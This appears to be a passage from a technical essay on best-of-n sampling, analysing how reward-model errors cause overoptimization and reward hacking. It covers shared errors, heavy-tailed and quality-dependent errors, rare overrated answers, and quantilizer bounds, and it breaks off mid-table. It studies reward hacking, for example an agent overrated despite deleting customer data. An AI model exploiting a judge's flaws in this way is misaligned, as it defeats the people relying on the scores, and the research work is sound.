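Drawing more samples starts to hurt when the new samples mostly replace winners near s* with higher-scoring answers. About one answer in six scores above s* when the standard deviation of wrong answers' scores is 1.5, and about one in 19 does when it is 1.3. The estimated best n is therefore roughly 6 in the first case and 19 in the second, much closer to the exact values of 5 and 15.

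Drawing more samples is especially risky on hard problems because the pool may contain few right answers or none. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) considers a system that accepts the top-scoring candidate if its score passes a threshold. If the number of good candidates is fixed, adding more candidates can only raise the probability that the system accepts a bad answer. In ordinary sampling the number of right answers grows too, but if each sample has a one in 10,000 chance of being right, the first few hundred mostly add wrong answers that might score well.

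### What real reward-model scores look like

Yano and colleagues tested their account on a public dataset with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. The problems cover competition mathematics, school word problems, formal proofs and programming contests. Six reward models scored the answers, and the paper tabulates their scores for three combinations of problem set and generator, giving 18 comparisons between right and wrong answers. Right answers had the higher mean score in all 18, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. On school word problems, for example, one 8-billion-parameter reward model gave right answers a mean of 6.4 and a variance of 2.2, and wrong answers a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 7.5.

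This is the pattern that leads to a rise and then a fall, but accuracy over all problems kept rising. With the same judge, accuracy rose from 33.5% at 32 draws to 39.5% at 8,192, and the three other judges with tabulated results also improved over this range. On the problems where the researchers identified reward hacking, accuracy with the 8-billion-parameter judge fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. A fall is expected because these problems were chosen for reward hacking, but its size shows how much harm more draws can do on some problems while average accuracy rises.

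Overall accuracy could rise while 71% of problems were in the rise-and-fall phase for two likely reasons. First, accuracy on those problems may start to fall only after thousands of draws, or never within any practical budget. Second, variance is a poor measure of the upper tail. On school word problems, wrong answers' scores were skewed towards low values with all six judges, so part of their extra variance came from very low scores, which are never selected. Scores were often not normal either. On competition mathematics problems answered by the model Pythia-12B, wrong answers' scores from three of the judges passed a normality test on only 9–23% of problems. In such cases, the outcome still depends on whether a right or wrong answer has the top score, but means and variances no longer determine which of the four phases a problem is in.

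### How shared errors enter the race

A shared error raises the scores of one group of wrong answers, such as those that treated minutes as hours in the earlier word problem. In a simple model, the scores of right and wrong answers, before any bonus, are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ. Right answers score higher on average, by d = μ_c − μ_w. A fraction f of the wrong answers contain a mistake that the judge shares, and the judge adds a bonus b to their scores without changing the spread.

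Without the bonus, accuracy would rise towards 100%. With it, the ratio of overrated wrong answers to right answers at score s is

((1 − p)f/p) · exp((b − d)(s − s₀)/σ²),

where s₀ is halfway between the mean scores of the two groups. If b is greater than d, this ratio grows without limit as s rises, so accuracy tends to 0, however small the fraction f. If b is less than d, the ratio shrinks to zero and accuracy tends to 100%. In the borderline case, b = d, the judge cannot distinguish the overrated answers from right ones, and accuracy tends to p/(p + (1 − p)f).

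The fraction determines how soon the decline comes. When b exceeds d, overrated answers begin to outnumber right ones at the score

s₀ + σ² · log(p/((1 − p)f)) / (b − d).

Making the shared mistake ten times rarer raises this score by 2.3σ²/(b − d), and higher scores take many more draws to reach. The table shows the accuracy of best-of-n when half the generator's answers are right, σ = 1 and d = 1.

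| Draws | b = 0.5, f = 10% | b = 2, f = 1% | b = 2, f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| 100 | 92% | 88% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 85% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 78% | 22% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A bonus smaller than the mean gap is nearly harmless, even when a tenth of the wrong answers receive it. With a bonus of 2, the damage depends heavily on how common the shared mistake is. If 1% of wrong answers contain it, best-of-n is still 85% accurate at 1,000 draws, and someone who tested only up to 100 draws would see accuracy rise throughout. If 10% contain it, accuracy peaks at 69% with about eight draws and falls below the generator's own accuracy of 50% well before 1,000.

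In this model, the means and variances of the two groups are a very poor guide to when the turnover occurs. The bonus spreads out the scores of wrong answers, raising their overall variance to σ² + f(1 − f)b². With b = 2 and f = 10%, wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.17 and the mean gap shrinks to 0.8. The formula for n* then gives about 100,000 draws, but accuracy actually peaks at about eight. With b = 0.5, wrong answers still have the larger variance, so the normal model predicts that accuracy will eventually fall to 0, when it actually tends to 100%. The normal model fails in both cases because it cannot represent a small group of wrong answers with unusually high scores.

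Some evidence from code generation fits this picture. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a reward model and a task, with 32 answers to each prompt. In six combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers were right less often than the average answer. All six involved Python programming problems, and none involved mathematics, science questions, general knowledge or instruction following. The wrong programs near the top were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, and more likely to be valid Python, to define the requested function and to include a description of it. A judge might plausibly reward these features whether or not a program works, although the comparison does not show that they caused the high scores.

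The same judge could also help with one generator and hurt with another. When the reward model Eurus-RM-7B scored programs written by Llama 3 8B, the top-scored eighth were correct 13 percentage points more often than that generator's average program. For Claude 3 Haiku's programs on problems from the same set, the top-scored eighth were correct 12.7 points less often than average. Accuracy fell by 17.8 points between its peak and 32 draws with Claude 3 Haiku, compared with 1.1 points with Llama 3 8B. For each of the other five judges with this problem, the top-scored samples were also better than average for some generators and worse for others.

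## What changes when the errors are heavy-tailed?

Best-of-n can lose its gains even when the judge's errors are independent of quality. This happens when very large errors are common enough that one of them nearly always produces the top score in a big pool.

### Heavy and light tails

The tail of a distribution is the probability P(X > t) that a value exceeds a high level t. A tail is light if this probability falls at least exponentially fast as t rises, and heavy if it falls more slowly than any exponential. In symbols, X is heavy-tailed if, for every c > 0,

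e^(ct) · P(X > t) → ∞ as t → ∞.

The normal distribution is light-tailed. A standard normal variable exceeds 4 about once in 32,000 draws, and it exceeds 8 about 50 billion times less often. Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom is also bell-shaped but heavy-tailed. A variable with this distribution exceeds 4 in 1.4% of draws and 8 in 0.2%, only about seven times less often. The Pareto and log-normal distributions are heavy-tailed too.

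### Two theorems about selecting above a threshold

Kwa and colleagues model selection as keeping only answers whose proxy score U = V + X exceeds a threshold t, and ask how the average true value V changes as t rises. Both of their theorems assume that the error X is independent of V and that V has a finite average.

In the heavy-tailed theorem, selection eventually achieves nothing:

E[V | U > t] → E[V].

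The theorem has two conditions. The error must be subexponential, which is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed. Subexponential means that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a high level about twice as often as a single error does, because one large error is nearly always responsible. The tail of V must also be lighter than the tail of X by enough that tᵖ · P(V > t)/P(X > t) → 0 for some p > 1.

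The light-tailed theorem is the one introduced in the previous section, where selection keeps working:

E[V | U > t] → ∞.

It requires an unbounded V and an error whose tail satisfies P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) → 0. Normal errors satisfy this, but exponential errors do not because their ratio is constant.

Both results depend on how much a better answer improves the chance of passing the threshold. An answer worth v passes if its error exceeds t − v. Its chance of passing, relative to an answer worth 0, is

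w(v) = P(X > t − v)/P(X > t),

and the average true value above the threshold is E[V · w(V)]/E[w(V)]. With heavy-tailed errors, w(v) tends to 1 for every fixed v as t rises, so good and bad answers pass almost equally often. With errors as light as the second theorem requires, each extra point of true value multiplies the chance of passing by a factor that grows without limit.

For example, suppose V is standard normal, X has a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, and the threshold is 20. An answer worth 3 is only 1.6 times as likely to pass as an average answer. Answers worth more than 3 are rare, so an error above 20 on its own is about 450 times as likely as such an answer combined with an error above 17. If the errors are instead normal with the same standard deviation, the combination is about 170,000 times as likely as an error above 20 on its own.

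The condition on V's tail matters because the two variables play symmetrical roles in the sum. If V has the much heavier tail, the top scores come from exceptional answers, and selection keeps yielding better answers. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) found that when both tails follow power laws and the goal has the heavier one, the correlation between measure and goal among the top candidates tends to 1.

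### From a threshold to best-of-n

In best-of-n, the runner-up's score, the second highest, acts as the threshold. If that score is t, the winner is a random answer that scores above t. The winner's expected true value is therefore E[V | U > t] averaged over the distribution of t. As n grows, the runner-up's score rises past any fixed level, so both limits also hold for best-of-n.

The table continues the example with V standard normal. The errors in the middle columns have a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose standard deviation is √3. The last column uses normal errors with the same standard deviation, which give a gain of m_n/2.

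| Draws | Winner's proxy score, t errors | Winner's true value, t errors | Winner's true value, normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 3.6 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 0.72 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 14 | 0.35 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 0.16 | 1.93 |
| 1,000,000 | 140 | 0.03 | 2.43 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the true value peaks at about 0.88 with roughly 20 draws, then falls back towards 0, the generator's average. The proxy score keeps rising, but by 1,000 draws almost all of it is error. With only four draws, the heavy-tailed judge is the better of the two because most of its errors are small, and the rare huge errors that account for much of the variance seldom appear in a small pool.

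These figures come from a formula that also explains the pattern. When V is standard normal and independent of X, and f is the density of the proxy score,

E[V | U = u] = −f′(u)/f(u).

The average true value at a given score is thus the rate at which the logarithm of the density is falling there. With the normal errors in the table, this rate is u/4, which grows without limit. With the t errors, it peaks at about 1 for scores near 3.5, which about 3% of answers exceed, and for large scores it is close to 4/u. An answer that scores 20 is worth about 0.2 on average, and one that scores 100 is worth about 0.04. Averaging over the winner's score gives

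expected true value of the winner = n(n − 1) ∫ f(u)² F(u)ⁿ⁻² du,

where F(u) is the share of answers scoring below u.

Exponential tails lie on the boundary. With Laplace errors, whose density falls exponentially on both sides of zero, the chosen answer's value would level off at about 0.82 in this example if the standard deviation were the same. This happens because, however high the score, an answer one point better needs an error one point smaller, which is about 2.3 times as likely. Gui and colleagues prove that the same three outcomes occur when V is bounded. Normal errors lead to the best possible value, Laplace errors to a plateau above the average, and Student-t, Pareto or log-normal errors back to the average.

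### How soon the decline comes

Gui and colleagues also work out how fast the gain disappears. For errors with a power-law tail in which P(X > t) falls like t^(−ν), the remaining gain at large n is approximately

(ν + 1) · Γ(1 + 1/ν) · σ_V²/s_n,

where Γ is the gamma function and s_n is the level that an error exceeds with probability 1/n. Since s_n grows like n^(1/ν), heavier tails, which have smaller ν, return to the average sooner. They prove this for bounded V, but it also fits the normal case above, where it gives about 0.35 at 1,000 draws, the same as the value in the table. With ν = 3, a thousandfold increase in draws cuts the remaining gain to a tenth.

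The peak also comes at a smaller n when the tails are heavier. When answers are either right or wrong and half are right, the best n is 5 for one degree of freedom, 11 for three, and 22 to 24 for five. Tripling the size of the errors barely changes the best n, but it reduces the gain at the peak.

If ν is large, the decline may never matter in practice. Gui and colleagues also simulated independent Student-t errors, with the same six correlations and 512-draw limit as in the previous section. True value declined at all six correlations when the errors had six or fewer degrees of freedom (ν ≤ 6). With 30 degrees of freedom, it kept rising up to the 512-draw limit, although the theory predicts an eventual decline. A more accurate judge delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from 12 draws to 32 and reduced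 the subsequent fall from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of true value.

That peak at 32 draws suggests that a rule of thumb from El-Mhamdi and Hoang is too cautious for best-of-n. They warn that, with power-law errors, selecting a smaller share of the candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal. At a correlation of 0.95, the rule would limit selection to the top third, or about three draws.

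Kwa and colleagues also ran best-of-n on synthetic data, with up to 65,536 draws and true values that varied twice as much as most of the errors. When the errors were normal, the true value of the selected draw rose steadily as the number of draws increased. With log-normal or Student-t errors, it peaked at around 100 to 1,000 draws in five of six combinations and much later in the sixth. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite average, selection never produced a clear gain.

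Independent errors therefore don't guarantee that gains last as n grows. But as long as the errors are independent, heavy tails cannot push the winner's expected true value below the generator's average, which is the expected value of a single draw. Kwa and colleagues call the return to this average "catastrophic Goodhart", but for best-of-n the harm is wasted computation and the loss of the gain that a smaller n would have kept.

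El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the term "strong Goodhart" when the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top candidates, and they show that this can happen with independent power-law errors. A poor answer needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and larger power-law errors overshoot it by more on average. Among the answers that pass, the worse ones therefore tend to have higher scores. This does not contradict the floor, because the passing answers as a group are still at least as good as the generator's average. In their example with uniformly distributed true values, the expected value rises, then falls sharply and settles at the average.

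### Combining tails with dependence

Dependence removes the floor. The table shows what can happen to the winner's expected true value as n grows.

| | Light-tailed errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent of V** | Never falls below the average. Rises without limit if V is unbounded and the errors are normal. Can level off if the errors are exponential. | Never falls below the average. Returns to it if V has a sufficiently lighter tail. Keeps rising if V has a much heavier tail. |
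| **Dependent on V** | Can rise without limit, but can also end below the average, for example when the judge is noisiest on poor answers. | Can fall to the worst value the generator produces, or without limit if there is no worst value. Can rise if the best answers have the heaviest-tailed errors. |

Selecting high-scoring answers can be disastrous when the judge's errors are heavy-tailed and depend on the answer's true value, even if the judge looks well behaved at every quality level. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct errors that average zero and have the same variance at every true value, but have slightly heavier tails for worse answers. As the score threshold for selection rises, the worst answers make up a growing share of those above it, and the expected true value of the selected answers falls without limit.

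*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example in which true value cannot go below zero. True value has an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and lower true values tend to come with larger errors. Overall, the errors follow a power law. As the score threshold rises, the expected true value of outputs above it tends to 0, the worst possible value. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, but this makes no difference in best-of-n for large n, because a lighter tail also makes high scores rarer. The winner's expected true value is then about 2/n whatever the power law, or about 0.02 at 100 draws.

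The distinction between a fixed threshold and a fixed n also explains an apparent conflict over light tails. For jointly normal V and X, where V has the larger variance, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that negative covariance raises the expected true value above a given threshold. But negative covariance also narrows the spread of scores, so n draws reach a lower score. At a fixed n, this narrowing usually outweighs the benefit, and best-of-n gains less. Their summary describes dependent light-tailed errors as benign, but the proof covers only this jointly normal case, not judges whose errors vary more on poor answers.

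### What is known about real reward models

Kwa and colleagues based their 2024 finding of light-tailed scores on two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 short texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal for Pythia on random tokens and for Starling on Llama's texts, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one they found scored only about 1.9 points above the average for Llama's texts, and Llama would almost never have written it.

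*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. It examines 5,000 scores for each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem. The bulk of the scores was often skewed, but the upper tail closely followed a truncated normal distribution.

These measurements are of scores rather than the errors the theorems describe. Under independence, heavy-tailed errors would give even average answers extreme scores. Light-tailed scores therefore suggest light-tailed errors, but this inference has two gaps.

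One gap is that the judge's error can depend on the answer's true value, V. If the judge's score, U, is bounded but some answers are extremely bad, the error U − V on those answers can be very large. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that the upper tail of the error is then essentially the lower tail of the true value. For example, an agent's action that deletes a customer's database might have a true value of −1,000 and a score of 7 out of 10. Errors like this can be heavy-tailed even when none of the scores is unusual.

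The other gap is the scale of the scores, which can change their tails without changing which response best-of-n picks. Suppose a judge adds an independent Student-t error to the true value and then maps the result into the range from 0 to 1, preserving the order. Its scores have no heavy tail, but best-of-n declines exactly as in the worked example. Conversely, exponentiating normally distributed scores makes them heavy-tailed without changing any winner.

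*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses "heavy-tailed" in a different sense. It rescales scores to lie between 0 and 1 and calls a tail heavy when many answers score close to the maximum. It models the share of answers within a distance d of the maximum as d^(1/κ), so about 32% of answers lie within 0.1 of the maximum when κ = 2 and only 1% do when κ = 0.5. Hsu, Lei and Chen estimated κ from 1,024 answers to each of 500 prompts and found that it varied widely between prompts.

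Their method uses this estimate to decide how strongly to favour high scores. An answer's chance of being chosen rises exponentially with its score when few answers are near the top, but only about linearly when many are. In tests on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with generators of 2 to 7 billion parameters and up to 1,024 draws, ordinary best-of-n typically improved and then declined. The adaptive method avoided the decline and was more accurate than a method that was always cautious. Hsu and colleagues note that the estimate of κ is unreliable with fewer than about 50 answers. The estimate also uses no information about correctness, so it cannot distinguish many good answers near the top from many overrated ones.

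When answers are either right or wrong, researchers can measure the errors more directly, because all wrong answers to a prompt have the same true value and the tail of their scores therefore has the same shape as the tail of their errors. Gui and colleagues recommend plotting the logarithm of the share of wrong answers that score above each threshold. A line that gets steadily steeper indicates a tail lighter than exponential, and one that flattens out indicates a heavy tail. They did not estimate error tails this way on their public dataset, which has only 32 answers per prompt.

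Instead, they relied on the comparison from the previous section, the accuracy of top-scoring answers minus average accuracy, which they call tail excess. It depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them cannot change it. Tail excess can also be used to test for dependence. If it is negative by more than chance would explain, the errors depend on quality, however heavy their tails. The same is true if the winner is worse on average than a single draw.

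In one experiment, four reward models scored 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems and 1,319 school word problems. When the models were given both question and answer, none of the eight combinations of model and problem set showed a statistically clear decline in accuracy as more answers were drawn. When Tulu-3 8B was given only the answers to the competition problems, accuracy peaked at four draws and fell by 6 percentage points by 256. The 1% of answers it scored highest were correct 3.1 percentage points less often than average, which heavy tails alone cannot explain. The missing question may not be the cause, because the decline largely disappeared when a placeholder replaced the question in the usual chat format.

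The researchers also tested whether tail excess could help choose n. On the public dataset, they used half the prompts to flag risky combinations of judge and task and choose a limit on n, then checked the limit on the other half. In the six Python programming combinations with negative tail excess, the limits raised accuracy by 9.2 points compared with always using 32 draws. Ordinary pairwise accuracy identified the risky combinations about as well as tail excess did. The spread of the top scores, which requires no correctness labels, did worse than chance.

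Kwa and colleagues write that independence "seems to be violated in practice". They do not rule out heavy tails as an explanation for overoptimization, since OpenAI's private reward models might have heavy-tailed errors even if open ones do not. They also expect heavy-tailed errors to become more likely if future systems learn from real-world outcomes such as trading profits, which are heavy-tailed.

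## Does it matter whether the overrated answers are common or rare for the generator?

If the errors are equally large, common overrated answers hurt selection in small pools, while rare ones hurt it only in large pools. The comparison changes when two judges have the same average squared error, because a judge can then make a huge error on a rare answer but only a small one on a common answer. Good answers can outscore a common answer that is only slightly overrated.

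### A model with one kind of overrated answer

Suppose that with probability p the generator gives an answer of true value −1 that the judge ranks above everything else. The true values of all other answers follow a standard normal distribution, and the judge scores them exactly. With probability (1 − p)ⁿ the pool contains no overrated answer, and the winner is the best of n ordinary answers. Otherwise the winner is worth −1. Therefore

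expected true value of the winner = (1 − p)ⁿ · m_n − (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ).

| Share overrated | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws | Best n | Value at best n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.52 | −0.98 | −1.00 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 1% | 1.30 | 0.28 | −1.00 | about 16 | 1.36 |
| 0.1% | 1.51 | 2.17 | 0.56 | about 100 | 2.17 |
| 0.01% | 1.54 | 2.47 | 2.84 | about 700 | 2.86 |
| None | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 | no limit | no limit |

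Gui and colleagues distinguish whether more draws eventually hurt from where the decline begins. In this model, more draws eventually hurt for every p above zero, because the value tends to −1, and p determines where the decline begins. If 5% of answers are overrated, best-of-n is worse than a single draw once n reaches 22. With 0.1% overrated, taking the best of 1,000 draws is still far better than taking a single draw.

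At the best n, the pool usually contains no overrated answers. The chance that it contains any is 23% in the first row, and it falls to 15%, 10% and 7% in the next three. The peak comes this early because returns from ordinary answers diminish quickly, while each new draw adds nearly the same risk as the last.

Rare overrated answers are hard to find in advance. The judge in the 0.1% row orders 99.8% of pairs correctly, and a developer who checks it on 500 random answers has a 61% chance of seeing no overrated answers.

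Rare overrated answers can do as much harm as common ones if they are bad enough. If 0.1% of answers are overrated and each is worth −100 instead of −1, the best n drops from about 100 to 6, where the winner is worth 0.66 on average. That peak is almost the same as when 5% of answers are overrated and each is worth −1. With the rare −100 answers, the winner of 100 draws is worth −7.25 on average.

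### Judges with the same average squared error

The rows of that table do not describe equally good judges, since a judge that overrates 5% of answers makes far more errors than one that overrates 0.1%. A fairer comparison might fix the average squared error over the generator's answers, ε². If the judge overrates a share p of answers by an amount Δ and scores the rest exactly, then ε² = pΔ², so

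Δ = ε/√p.

The next table uses the same generator, with ε² = 0.25 in every row. The judge no longer always ranks the overrated answers first. It scores them −1 + Δ, so an ordinary answer beats them if its true value is higher than that.

| Share overrated | Size of error | Score | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws | 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
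| 5% | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 1% | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.1% | 15.8 | 14.8 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.6 | −1.0 |
| 0.01% | 50.0 | 49.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 0.8 |

The common errors are now nearly harmless. When a quarter of the answers are overrated, they score no higher than an average ordinary answer, and almost any pool contains an ordinary answer that scores higher. In the 1% row, only about one ordinary answer in 32,000 scores above 4, so the judge picks overrated answers until the pool is very large. In the 0.1% row, it would take about 10⁴⁹ draws to find an ordinary answer that scores as high as the overrated ones.

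The most damaging frequency depends on n. As long as the overrated answers outscore everything else, the winner's average error is

ε · (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/√p,

which is largest when p is about 1.26/n. An answer much rarer than that seldom appears in the pool, and a more common one cannot have as large an error. For 100 draws the worst frequency is about 1.3%, and for 10,000 draws it is about 0.013%.

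If the two judges instead had the same plain average error pΔ, rarer errors would be worse at every n, because the error Δ would grow even faster as p shrinks. So whether common or rare errors are worse depends on what the two judges have in common.

An example in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows the same dependence with exact figures. A generator has five possible outputs, and two judges, proxy A and proxy B, score them. Proxy A's main defect is that it overrates the two rarest outputs, while proxy B's is that it overrates the most common one.

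| Output | Share | True value | Score, proxy A | Score, proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

A single draw has an expected value of 0.3085. With proxy A, the winner's expected value rises to 0.680 at eight draws, then falls, dropping below 0.3085 at 87 draws and approaching 0.100 as the number of draws grows. With proxy B, it falls immediately, to 0.179 with two draws and 0.051 with four, because half of the generator's outputs are the answer that the judge wrongly prefers.

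The largest error is 0.90 for both judges, but proxy B's average squared error is about 26 times proxy A's. If proxy B had an error only on output a, and its average squared error equaled proxy A's, output a would score about 0.18. Outputs b, c and d would score higher, and best-of-n would tend to 0.90, the best value available.

The example also shows that the harm doesn't depend only on how far selection moves the output distribution. At its best point, selection with proxy A has moved the distribution by a KL divergence of 1.11. Selection with proxy B can never move it by more than log 2, or 0.69, yet it drives the true value to zero. Wahi concludes that a small shift can do great harm if it concentrates on a flaw that is already common.

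### The n-fold bound and quantilizers

Best-of-n returns any given answer with at most n times the generator's probability, no matter how the judge's errors relate to quality or how heavy their tails are. It can only return an answer that it has drawn, and the chance that at least one of n draws produces an answer of probability q is at most nq.

The bound also follows from the selection weight nF(u)ⁿ⁻¹ used earlier, which is at most n because F(u) is at most 1. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives the winner's density in this form for continuous scores without ties. *BOND* (2024) derives the exact distribution for answers that can recur, and the same bound holds there.

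Now give each answer a harm h that is never negative. Since no answer becomes more than n times as likely,

expected harm of the winner ≤ n · expected harm of a single draw.

This bound is most useful when overrated answers are rare. If 0.1% of answers are overrated, best-of-100 sampling returns one with probability at most 10%, and the exact figure in the model above is 9.5%. If 5% are overrated, the bound is 500%, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%.

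Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built a decision rule called a quantilizer on this reasoning. It ranks the actions in a trusted base distribution by estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) states that picking from the top 10% therefore multiplies the expected cost by at most 10, and picking from the top 1% by at most 100. Among rules with the same limit on cost, the quantilizer achieves the highest estimated value.

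Best-of-n has the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 1/n, but it spreads its choices more widely. When n is large, about 63% of its winners come from the top 1/n of answers. If 0.1% of answers are overrated in the model above, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% has an expected true value of 2.33, compared with 2.17 for best-of-100. If 5% are overrated, the entire top 1% is overrated, and every answer the quantilizer picks has a true value of −1.

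The guarantee therefore needs a generator that seldom makes the mistakes the judge misses. *When to use quantilization* states this condition for a teacher who writes a reward function and also demonstrates the task. The teacher may forget some possible failures, but not the ones they often commit. A judge that shares its generator's common mistakes breaks this condition. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers building a quantilizer by sampling repeatedly from a language model and keeping the top output, and also concludes that the method needs a base distribution one already trusts.

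The direction of the judge's errors also matters. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's result as a bound on true performance. In the terms used here, suppose the judge never underrates an answer and its average error over the generator's answers is k. Then the expected true value of the selected answer is at least its expected score minus k/q. If the judge can underrate answers by up to c, the guarantee weakens by a further (1/q − 1)c. This is because overrating and underrating can cancel in the average, so k can be small even when individual errors are large. With k = 0.01 and q = 1%, the possible loss is 1 point when c = 0 but 10.9 points when c = 0.1.

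Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games with misleading rewards. They achieved higher true performance than agents trained to maximize the misleading reward in all three. But they clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations only in a task with a hopping robot, when they copied the top 1%. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game, the only game the guarantee covered. The quantilizers were neural networks that only approximated the rule, which may explain part of the shortfall.

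The n-fold bound applies to a single selection, and repeated selection can multiply it. Taylor identified this as a weakness of quantilizers. Bhandari and colleagues tested a version of best-of-n that selects at every turn. With four proposals per turn, it can make a particular sequence of ten actions up to 4¹⁰ times as likely, or about a million times. If the harm comes from the whole sequence rather than single actions, the expected harm can grow by the same factor. Choosing once among four complete attempts limits the factor to four.

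### Bounds from the average squared error

The n-fold bound also limits how far the judge can overrate the winner. Let w be the factor by which best-of-n changes an answer's probability. It averages 1 over the generator's answers and never exceeds n, so the average of w² is at most n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

average size of the winner's error = E[w · |X|] ≤ √(E[w²] · E[X²]) ≤ √(n · ε²).

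Huang and colleagues obtain the part of their bound that grows with n in this way. The derivation doesn't assume independence. For continuous scores, the average of w² is exactly n²/(2n − 1), so the limit is about 0.71 · ε√n. The 1% row of the table with fixed squared error comes close to this limit. At 100 draws, the winner's average error is 3.2 and the limit is 3.5.

Huang and colleagues' full bound compares best-of-n with any other way of answering the prompt, which they call the comparator. It depends on coverage, C, which is the ratio of the comparator's probability to the generator's, averaged over the comparator's answers. If the comparator always gives one excellent answer that the generator produces 1% of the time, C is 100. True values and scores lie between 0 and R. Then, up to a constant factor,

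comparator's value − winner's value ≤ R · C · log(R/ε)/n + √(n · ε²),

provided n is at least a constant times C · log(R/ε). The first term falls as n grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain something as good as the comparator's answers. The second term rises because the pool also gives the judge more chances to overrate something.

The two terms balance when n is about (R · C · log(R/ε)/ε)^(2/3). With R = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring the constants, they balance at about 280 draws, and each term is then 0.17. Reducing ε to 0.001 raises the balancing point to about 1,700 draws and lowers each term to 0.04. A tenfold improvement in the judge reduces the guaranteed loss only about fourfold because, ignoring logarithms, the loss is proportional to ε^(2/3).

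Huang and colleagues prove that this is the best general guarantee for best-of-n. For any n, there is a case where the loss is at least about √(n · ε²), up to logarithmic factors and capped at the full range of values. For every n, there is also a case where the loss is at least about ε^(2/3), so no choice of n can guarantee a smaller loss. Their more cautious algorithm can reduce the loss to order ε.

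A simple version of the worst case has three answers. One is ordinary and worth 0, one is excellent and worth 1, and a third appears with probability 1/(2n). The judge gives this third answer the top score of 1, although it is worth only 1 − Δ, where Δ = √(n · ε²) if that is below 1. With n = 100 and ε = 0.05, the rare answer has a probability of 0.5% and is worth 0.5. Best-of-100 draws the rare answer 39% of the time and returns it whenever it is drawn. Overrating it therefore lowers the average value of the returned answer by about 0.2, although the judge's typical error is only 0.05.

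In the worst case, the probability of the bad answer depends on the number of draws, n, so a single generator need not incur the full √(n · ε²) loss at every n. The guarantee also improves when no answer is more than C∞ times as likely under the comparator as under the generator. The first term then falls exponentially, like R · exp(−n/C∞), and a well-chosen n brings the loss down to order ε. If answers are either right or wrong and the generator is right 10% of the time, C∞ is 10 for a comparator that picks at random among the generator's right answers.

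*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) argues against measuring judges by squared error, because doubling every score changes the squared error but not the winner. It instead uses ε_pw, the share of pairs that the judge orders wrongly, and measures success by win rate, the probability that the selected answer beats a fresh draw from the generator. The judge's errors contribute n · ε_pw · log(1/ε_pw) to the paper's bound, up to a constant. Under these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any selection method can guarantee, up to a logarithmic factor.

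The disagreement is mostly about rare, large errors. An answer that the generator gives 0.1% of the time can affect only about 0.2% of pairs, however badly the judge overrates it, so a low ε_pw does not rule out a huge error on a rare answer. Win rate likewise doesn't measure how bad a losing answer is. In the earlier case where 0.1% of answers are overrated and worth −100, the judge's pick from 100 draws beats a fresh draw about 90% of the time, yet its average value is −7.25. Win rate is a sensible measure for chat replies, where a bad answer does the user little harm, but it would be a poor one for an agent that could delete a customer's data.

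### When the judge favours likely answers

A simple model of a frequency-linked error is a familiarity bonus of β points for every tenfold increase in an answer's frequency. An answer ten times rarer than another must then score β points higher before the bonus to win.

The table applies this to a generator with four answers. Each score includes a bonus of β times the base-10 logarithm of the answer's share. Apart from this bonus, the judge's only error is scoring the rare bad answer 3 instead of −2.

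| Answer | Share | True value | Score, β = 0 | Score, β = 2 | Score, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common mistake | 60% | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | −1.1 |
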